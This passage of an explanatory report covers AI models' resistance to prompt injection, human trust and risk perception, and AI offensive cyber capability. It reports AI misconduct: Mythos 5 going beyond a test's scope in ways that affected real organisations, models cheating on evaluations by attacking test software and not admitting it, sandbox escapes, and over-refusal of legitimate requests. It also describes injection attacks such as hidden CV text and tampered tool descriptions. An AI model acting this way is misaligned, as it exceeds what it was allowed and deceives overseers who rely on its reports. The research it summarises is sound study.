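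Later cards report improvement. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that analysed the card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate for adaptive attacks on coding agents of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The comparison is meaningful only if Anthropic ran both models with the same safeguards. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to fewer customers with fewer restrictions. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. However, it scored between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on tests of safe coding and computer use.

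A model that resists attacks better can also refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6. On coding tests related to hacking, Sonnet 5 also refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it refused legitimate requests more often too. A refund assistant with the same tendency would treat some honest complaints as fraud.

The clearest evidence for the effect of training comes from Google DeepMind (2025), which reported in May that training Gemini specifically to ignore injected instructions had significantly lowered the success rate of attacks, with little effect on its ordinary performance. So robustness can improve while ability stays about the same. The improvement was not enough, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was still the easiest model to fool in Gray Swan's second competition.

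### Misconduct without an attacker

A model that resists strangers' instructions may still break rules on its own initiative. AISI asked Mythos 5, which had a record result on prompt injection, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

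AISI has also looked for a general link between ability and rule-breaking. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut to a goal, for instance by attacking the test software to get the answer. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted to. One model, given a task that was accidentally impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

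AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of a model's training substantially affect how much it cheats. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 475 runs each. With that many runs, chance could easily produce gaps of up to four percentage points, so these results don't show a difference among the three OpenAI models. Opus 4.7 seems to cheat less than GPT-5.4, though not by much. The true rates may be higher, because the automated monitor that counted the attempts could miss some.

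Two models that cheat at the same rate can still pose different risks, because the kinds of cheating AISI found varied widely. Common kinds included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that were not the target. Asking a model about it afterwards was not a reliable check, because models did not always admit to an attempt and described it as wrong less than half the time.

A model can also become more capable and better behaved at the same time. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's findings that Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5, was better at finding software flaws and, in controlled tests, less prone to escape from a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to confine a model.

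Some of that improvement may not carry over to ordinary use, since models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Harm can also rise even if models cheat less often. AISI warns that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are more damaging and harder to detect.

### What these comparisons can separate

Models from different developers differ in almost every way, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate the effect of capability. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, a November 2026 paper on injections into compliance documents, attacks worked most often on three small open models, less often on GPT-4o and least often on Claude Sonnet 5. Capability could explain this pattern, but Sonnet 5 is also much newer than the other models, and its developer puts a lot of work into resisting injections.

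Comparing successive models from one developer removes some of these differences. But ability and safety training still change together, so comparing Mythos 5 with 5.2 doesn't show how much each contributed. To find out, a developer would have to give models of several sizes the same safety training, then attack them all in the same way. Google's 2025 result comes closest to isolating the effect of safety training, and GLM-5.3 shows that high ability is not enough without it. On present evidence, safety training probably matters more than ability, although ability may make the training more effective.

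The design of a test can also change the ranking. Gray Swan's second competition ran most models without step-by-step reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 had it switched on. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) found that the order of models changed when attackers could continue a conversation instead of sending a single message. The test with continued conversations is closer to the situation of a customer who argues with the refund assistant over six emails.

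### What a buyer may infer from a reputation

A model's reputation for strong general capability should only slightly change the retailer's estimate of how well it resists attacks. If the retailer knows only that a model leads the rankings in science and coding, it might expect somewhat better resistance than average, with a wide margin of error. It has better evidence if the model is the successor to one it already uses from the same developer, and better evidence still if the model has done well against persistent attackers in a setting that involves email and payments.

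Reputations also go out of date. A buyer who learned from the second competition that Gemini models were easy to fool would have been wrong to assume the same of Gemini 4 Argon a year later. A good record on one kind of failure also doesn't carry over to another. Mythos 5 resisted injections unusually well but still went beyond the scope of AISI's test, so a retailer that chose it for its resistance to injections would have needed separate evidence about whether it stayed within scope.

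The retailer can sensibly use reputation to decide which two or three models to test for the refund assistant. It should test them with the email software, tools and safeguards it intends to use, and keep the refund limit at $200 during testing. If the best model lets through 1% of hostile emails, compared with 5% for the old one, the retailer can keep the $200 limit and lose less money, or raise the limit to as much as $1,000, at which point it would be no safer than before.

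## Do descriptions and trust change how people judge risk?

People who read the retailer's test results will already have an opinion about AI, formed partly by what they have read elsewhere. Critics of AI coverage worry especially that human-like wording, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", will make readers overestimate the technology. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this idea on 815 American adults with no background in computer science.

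### Human-like wording and alarming content

Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading extracts from three published articles. Most read neutral explainers, either about language models or about the recommendation systems that shops and streaming services use. The researchers edited each set into two versions. In one, nobody fully understands how the systems "think and make the decisions they do"; in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, including an account of Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

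The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, the value of safety testing, and whether AI is good for society. To isolate the effect of wording, Hou and colleagues compared how far answers moved in the two versions:

effect of wording = (after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version)

They then calculated Bayes factors. An ordinary significance test may find nothing because there is no effect or because the sample is too small, and its result doesn't distinguish the two. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

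BF₁₀ = P(data, if there is an effect) ÷ P(data, if there is none)

A Bayes factor of 5 means that the data are five times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none, and a Bayes factor of one-fifth means they are five times as likely if there is none. Someone who thought both equally likely beforehand should put the chance of no effect at five in six after seeing a value of one-fifth. Statisticians usually treat values between one-third and 3 as too weak to establish whether there is an effect.

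With both subjects combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording for 12 of the 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive for the other, a question about whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect for seven outcomes and was inconclusive for five, and there was weak evidence of an effect on the teacher question.

The alarming articles did change opinions. Readers had a less positive view of AI's impact on society (Bayes factor 147,324) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 36.87). The result for loss of human control was inconclusive, although that was a major theme of the articles. Views on the replacement of workers hardly changed.

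A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence, so the first figure doesn't mean that opinions about society shifted 4,000 times as far as opinions about testing. A rough conversion, using the 97 readers, gives a moderate average shift of about 0.6 standard deviations for society and a fairly small one of about 0.35 for testing. In the comparison of wording, 366 people read a human-like version and 352 read a plain one. The margin of error was about 0.15 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects might build up over years of exposure.

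The finding about safety testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests, because participants answered different questions on that subject before and after reading, whereas they answered the same question about society both times. A more important limitation for the retailer is that the study measured public attitudes. Participants didn't rate the risk of a particular system, and a person who thinks AI is bad for society can still approve a $2,000 refund limit.

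Hou and colleagues cite earlier experiments that fit this pattern. In 2024, Nanna Inie and colleagues found that human-like descriptions of AI products did not affect trust in them overall. In 2025, John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy also found no overall effect when they labelled AI in cars "trustworthy" or "reliable". Both teams suggested that the effect may depend on the technology and the exact words. By contrast, Risa Palm and colleagues found in 2025 that how a text frames AI affects Americans' support for developing it.

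### Using a system that seems human

People may react differently when the system itself talks like a person. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people use versions of a financial adviser with different human-like designs. They defined risk as how dangerous it would be to follow the adviser's recommendation.

The more human the adviser seemed, the more people trusted its competence and goodwill, and people with more trust saw less risk. Statisticians call this link between humanness and risk through trust an indirect effect, and they calculate it by multiplying the sizes of its two steps. With invented figures, if each point of perceived humanness goes with 0.4 more points of trust, and each point of trust goes with 0.3 fewer points of perceived risk, the indirect effect is 0.4 × −0.3, or −0.12.

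Among people who knew a lot about finance, the relationship reversed, and a more humanlike adviser was associated with higher perceived risk. An experienced payments manager and a new recruit might therefore draw opposite conclusions about risk from the same friendly draft.

Reani and colleagues controlled the adviser's design but could not control how human each participant found it or how much they trusted it. Someone who trusts easily may rate the adviser high on humanness and trust and low on risk. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that trust in a system's competence lowers perceived risk than its large sample suggests.

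Users can also have false beliefs about how their conversations are protected when a chatbot seems human. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans about using general-purpose chatbots for mental health. Participants confused the chatbots' apparent empathy with human accountability, and wrongly believed that the privacy rules for therapists covered their conversations.

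Warnings may make people doubt a chatbot's answers without much changing their overall trust in chatbots. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested real-time warnings for chatbot users. Afterwards, participants considered the answers less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots fell by only 0.07 points, which was not statistically significant. The study compared one period with an earlier one, so something other than the warnings may have caused the change in perceived correctness.

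### Noticing that an agent has gone wrong

People's stated trust is a poor guide to what they notice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with agents on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or preparing a medical report. Each person completed three of nine scenarios, all of which contained an attack that made the agent act against its user's interests. In one, hidden text in a CV changed the ranking of candidates. In another, a tampered tool description made a travel agent inflate a price to favour a particular seller.

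Before starting, 97.0% of participants reported moderate to high trust in AI to perform tasks correctly, and 75.9% said they often checked its output. But when the only warning was a notice at the start, they noticed something odd in just 8.6% of cases, even counting "unsure" answers as noticing. Only 2.7% correctly described what had happened.

Despite these figures, participants may have told the truth about checking. One said they looked only for simple syntax errors and trusted the agent with the logic, a check that would miss nearly all of these attacks. People who said they often checked did no better than the rest (8.26% against 8.22%). Because every task contained an attack, the study also can't show how often people would report something odd in an agent's work when there was no attack.

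Li and colleagues tried three kinds of warning and compared participants who had advanced technical expertise with the others.

| Warning | All participants | Technical experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| An alert that interrupts the task | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

They call the lower figures for experts a paradox, and suggest that experts focus on the quality of the output and take the process for granted. But they report no significance test for this comparison. The rates in the first row match 14 detections in 207 tasks by experts and 33 in 342 by others, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Experts had lower figures in all three rows, so the difference may be real. A safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible protection.

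For the comparison between warnings, the paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its tables show groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the tables are right, the assignment was less balanced than the text describes. The interrupting alert seems to have helped most where checking was easy. It raised detection from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings. Some people who missed an attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system.

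People with low trust in the agent during the task noticed 23.19% of attacks, while people with high trust noticed 7.02%. High trust may not have caused people to miss attacks, because spotting something odd naturally lowers trust in the agent. Trust measured before the task is a better test, but the results conflict. One analysis found no difference in detection between people with high and low initial trust. Another found that the 85 people who noticed an attack had started with slightly lower trust than those who did not (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5).

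Past trouble with AI predicted somewhat better whether people noticed attacks. People who had experienced problems, or thought they might have, noticed 9.52% of attacks, compared with 5.04% for those who reported none.

Recognising a serious risk did not help people catch it either. Participants rated the medical task the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. A member of the retailer's staff could likewise rate refund fraud as a high risk on a form and still approve a fraudulent refund.

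### Deciding what to allow

Software developers who use programming agents often face such decisions, because the agents ask permission to run commands or change files. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Most of these practitioners based their decision on the action they were being asked to allow. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2% were more willing in an isolated environment. Most (61.7%) would not allow access to sensitive data under any circumstances. Trust in the tool or its vendor, "based on experience or reputation", made 57.0% more willing, a smaller majority than for either limit on access. The question combined experience with reputation, so the result doesn't establish whether reputation alone would persuade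 someone who had never used the tool.

Some people checked less closely as they gained experience. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 31.8% supervised an agent less after it had performed reliably. Although 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

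These are self-reports, and people probably describe their own behavior too favorably. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. Anthropic's experiment with paid developers is better evidence, because most of them failed to refuse a clearly dangerous request.

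Rules set in advance don't necessarily solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some wrote standing rules, while others approved each action or relied on an automated reviewer. The standing rules stopped less overreach than either alternative. The rule writers mostly chose "ask me", which deferred the decision, and they later explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

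A small study of students also suggests that people judge actions separately. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with the agent OpenClaw. Emailing a professor had the lowest trust rating (3.10 out of 5) and the highest demand for prior approval (4.65). The students did not react the same way to checking which version of an assignment to submit, although the stakes were higher, perhaps because they could verify the answer first. Some regretted delegating even when the result was good, because the agent had acted without first showing them what it would do.

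Like the email, a refund is hard to take back and a customer sees it, so the retailer's staff may watch refunds closely in the first week. The practitioners' answers suggest that staff will find it harder to keep watching closely after several months without an obvious mistake.

### How professionals explain the risk

People who defend computer systems for a living seem to worry about excessive trust. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks and respond to them. Participants rated the impact and likelihood of five risks chosen by the researchers: invented answers, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. They rated over-reliance highest in almost all the interviews.

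Participants blamed the model less than the people and data around it. About half said the model invented answers because it lacked context, for example when an organisation had not told it about normal backups. They attributed over-reliance to time pressure, tiredness and habit. One manager described how staff might skip a review because the tool had been working well, then skip another, until the model was making decisions even though nobody had chosen to let it.

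The researchers had left prompt injection off their list because it is a method of attack, but participants kept raising it on their own. One participant rated the danger high for models open to the public and lower for private ones. That rating is based on exposure, so it would not change with the model's reputation.

These interviews show what professionals worry about, but not whether those worries are accurate. One participant who used language models daily admitted to not fully understanding them. Thurner and colleagues caution that security experts may misjudge why a model fails. The ranking also can't be compared with OWASP's vote, which put prompt injection first, because interview participants couldn't rate prompt injection alongside the other five.

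Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the psychological theory of dread and unfamiliarity on 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT. The workers rated seven digital hazards on scales from 1 to 7.

| Hazard | Risk | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of login details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
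| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was the least familiar of the seven hazards, but only browsing seemed less risky. This ranking partly reflects which hazards were listed, since phishing is harmful by definition while generative AI has many ordinary uses. The differences between individuals are more informative. Workers who dreaded AI more also rated it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, while unfamiliarity had almost no relationship with perceived risk (−0.05). Dread accounts for about 22% of the variation in the risk ratings (0.47²), though a survey taken at one time can't show whether dread raises perceived risk or perceived risk raises dread.

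The IT workers also believed more strongly than the others that they were safer than people of the same age and expertise, which can't be true of all of them. Carbone and colleagues suggest that people who take precautions may come to feel that the precautions make them safe.

Some people who describe models in magical terms still examine them. In *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models for work or amusement. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, when the activity had no settled name. Participants most often called it "prompt engineering", but others used "alchemy", "scrying" and "spellcasting", and one liked to call prompts spells and models demons.

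These people spent hours looking for ways to break the models, although critics of mystique would expect such language to discourage scrutiny. The participant who spoke of demons said the joke was a way to admit how little anyone understood, and so a reminder not to get carried away by "your own hype". The most common metaphor was a more conventional one, of the model as a fortress with walls, guards and back doors. Inie and colleagues recruited people because they tested models, so the interviews provide little evidence of how the same language affects a manager who never runs a test.

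### Which influences have support

Alarming content has the best experimental support as an influence on how people judge risk. It changed some opinions within one sitting, though only among the public and only on some subjects. Human-like wording probably has little immediate effect, and assessors have more important concerns than whether a supplier says its model "thinks".

People seem to become less watchful after getting a run of good results themselves, and those who have had trouble before tend to be slightly better at detecting problems. The evidence comes from surveys and correlations, but the pattern appears in several different groups. Among people who know little about the subject, those who trust a system's competence more tend to see less risk. It is still uncertain whether trust causes them to see less risk, and the pattern may reverse among knowledgeable people.

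Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varied how capable a model seemed and measured how professionals rated the risk of a deployed system. The closest study is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, in which nine experts' estimates of AI's effect varied more as the benchmark tasks the AI could solve became harder. Reputation may therefore influence judgements most when models are highly capable, since specialists disagree more about their effects. But the experts were estimating criminal activity in general, and the researchers told them what the AI could do.

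Researchers could test this directly by giving 200 professional assessors the same diagram, permissions and refund limit for the refund assistant. Half would read that the model was new and widely admired, and the other half that it was an ordinary older one. In each half, some assessors would also receive results from 1,000 hostile emails, 50 of which had succeeded. Everyone would then estimate the attack success rate and the monthly loss, set a refund limit, and divide five days of testing among the possible risks.

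Assessors without the test results can reasonably give the model's reputation some weight, but for those who have the results it should hardly matter. Suppose an assessor initially expects a success rate of 0.5% and gives that expectation as much weight as 50 test emails. The revised estimate should be:

(0.005 × 50 + 50) ÷ (50 + 1,000) = 4.8%

That is almost the same as the 5% in the results. If assessors who had seen the results still wrote down 1% for the admired model, its reputation would be distorting their estimates.

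About 200 security professionals would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the two descriptions. Checking whether test results shrink that difference by 0.4 standard deviations would take about 800, which is a lot to recruit. Researchers could use fewer if each person assessed several systems.

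## Have warnings about powerful models held up?

A model's reputation often begins with a warning from its developer. Someone assessing a deployment may have to decide how much of that warning to believe months before outsiders can test the model. Several such warnings are now old enough to compare with what happened later.

### Two early cases

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. It released only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. By then, it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

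OpenAI was right that language models would help people write convincing spam, but GPT-2 itself seems to have made little difference. A company that rebuilt its email defences in 2019 because of GPT-2 would have done so several years before it needed to.

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, examined about 2,800 ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. It attributed about 80% of the attacks to groups that used AI. That autumn, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. MIT took the paper off its website in early November.

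The 80% figure would have been easy to misread even with good evidence. If a gang carries out 100 attacks a year and uses a chatbot to polish one ransom note, a count based on groups includes all 100 as AI attacks.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, by the American think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits so that companies could find flaws in their own software before attackers had similar models.

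*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by policy analysts at IAPS, called for urgent action on a national security risk. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The sceptic accepted some of the results, but objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that it was unclear what role humans had played in finding the flaws. These are good reasons to be uncertain about a developer's claims, but they don't show that the claims are false. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, answered critics who had called an explainer video by the podcast 80,000 Hours alarmist, and gave the critics a 50/50 chance of being right.

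AISI soon tested the model itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls it a step up from earlier models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. But Quinn reported on the technology site Digit that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

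Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while the earlier version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed it in three. Chance could easily produce that gap with only ten attempts each. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, an industrial control network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

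### What Epoch AI found

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separately considers two abilities that an attacker needs. Discovery means finding a weakness in software, and exploitation means working out how to use a known weakness, for instance to run the attacker's own code.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index that mainly measures exploitation. On it, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

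Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests, and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI attributed the apparent tie partly to testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to Glasswing participants. Some benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the models, because both scored close to the maximum.

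The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But companies were also spending far more on looking for flaws, and Epoch AI could not separate the effect of this spending from the effect of the model.

Suppose a software company spent $10,000 on AI scans last year and found 20 flaws, then spends $50,000 on scans with a new model and finds 70. The new scans found 3.5 times as many flaws, but only 1.4 per $1,000 instead of 2. The new model could still be better, since the company probably found the easiest flaws first. The company would have to run both models on the same code with the same budget to find out.

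The result from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, comes closer to a fair test. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview, which then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. There may have been few flaws left to find, but that would mean the earlier tools were already good.

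Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting flaws. In finding them, its advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which were serious. That can still matter a good deal, because people have to check every report. If a team receives 100 reports that each take an hour to check, cutting the false ones from 80 to 20 saves 60 hours.

### A hardened network

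AISI's spring tests did not show whether a model could break into a well-defended network. AISI then built harder test networks and spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike earlier test networks, it has no deliberately weak path for the model to find. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. It had to obtain the scrambled password of an administrator in the research department, which would give it control of that department's Windows computers.

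AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) came out on 1 December.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer", so even specialists who test these models had underestimated them.

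Several of the conditions favoured the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A Windows feature that protects stored login details was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
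- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The router mistake matters most for a company that relies on a strong perimeter, because the test doesn't show that the models could have got through one. The network also had no cloud services, old systems or real users. Old systems and users often give an attacker easier ways in, so leaving them out may have made the task harder. AISI thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the models' results.

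Safeguards hinder customers who want to misuse the public version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, but an attacker would need many successful requests to carry out a 15-hour attack, and OpenAI also monitors accounts.

The jump from no successes to complete success may also overstate how suddenly ability changed. If an attack requires 20 independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes about 1% of attacks (0.8²⁰), while one that succeeds 99% of the time completes about 82% (0.99²⁰). *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, found a less abrupt change. On challenges involving real software and hardware, success at the "Hard" level rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither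 model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite".

### What defenders met in 2026

In the spring, NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* told organisations to expect a surge in fixes for old flaws, which has since happened. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that public databases had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year.

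Most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, so the numbers don't show that software suddenly became worse. Clubic also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. That is 1,400 flaws out of 100,000, compared with at most about 700 in 2025. If VulnCheck counted the same way in both years, defenders faced about twice as many exploited flaws. The share for 2026 could also rise, since attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded in the autumn.

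Finding a flaw helps defenders only when somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a confirmed fix. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without updating the ledger, but the gap is so large that many flaws probably remained unfixed.

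Attacks rose later than patches did. In September, Sanabria had seen no increase in zero-day use and guessed that criminals didn't need zero-days while flaws several years old still worked (*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, 2026). *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record numbers of patches without a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Even then, experts had not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws software makers were finding.

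Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers used freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their activity was noisy enough to detect easily. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of it. AI therefore changed what defenders faced mostly by making familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and there is little sign so far that criminals are using the capabilities that made Mythos Preview famous.

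### Judging a discovery that nobody will describe

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and they say the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than previously planned.

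Outsiders cannot check the mathematics themselves, so they have to rely on others' checks. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the NCSC, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The NCSC saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation is much better evidence than the companies' word, because it belongs to GCHQ, an intelligence agency with its own cryptographers, and has no model to sell. The companies' decision to switch sooner is weaker evidence, but it still counts because switching takes money and effort that publicity alone would not require.

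Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report about RSA-2048, a widely used standard in online finance, and reports that Bitcoin's price fell sharply. Bitcoin authorises payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, not RSA, so the news that RSA-2048 was unbroken gave Bitcoin owners little reassurance. But the fall in price is not evidence that anyone has broken those signatures. Most traders knew no more about the method than anybody else, and people may sell because they expect others to.

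On 30 November, Anthropic published a different cryptographic attack in papers detailed enough for outsiders to judge it properly. The attack concerned lattice cryptography, the basis of the main quantum-resistant standards. A panel of cryptographers examined the papers in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) and found that the attack did not break the American standards.

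The retailer can't score the severity of the secret weaknesses because it doesn't know which systems they affect or how hard they are to exploit. It can list where it and its suppliers still use older encryption, and ask its payment provider when it will switch. It should start with data that must stay secret for years, since an attacker can copy encrypted records now and decrypt them later.

### Ability, access and effect

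In these cases, warnings about what models can do have held up better than claims about what attackers are doing with them. Anthropic was right about exploitation, and the Astra models did more than AISI expected. The claim that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks had no good evidence. The NCSC's predictions about practical effects held up better, perhaps because it predicted more patches and faster versions of known attacks. Six or seven cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and they are famous cases, not a random sample.

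Part of the gap between ability and effect comes from access, since criminals could not simply rent Mythos Preview in April. Warnings can also prevent the harm they describe. If Glasswing participants fixed flaws before attackers found them, fewer attacks followed, and the original warning looks more exaggerated than it was. Policymakers face a version of this problem that Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed.

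A company can deal with some of this by asking how each piece of news changes its own assessment. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on the same day as the Zero Energy result, says that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. NCSC also warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It expects open models to reach a comparable level during 2027, which gives companies a rough deadline for making changes.

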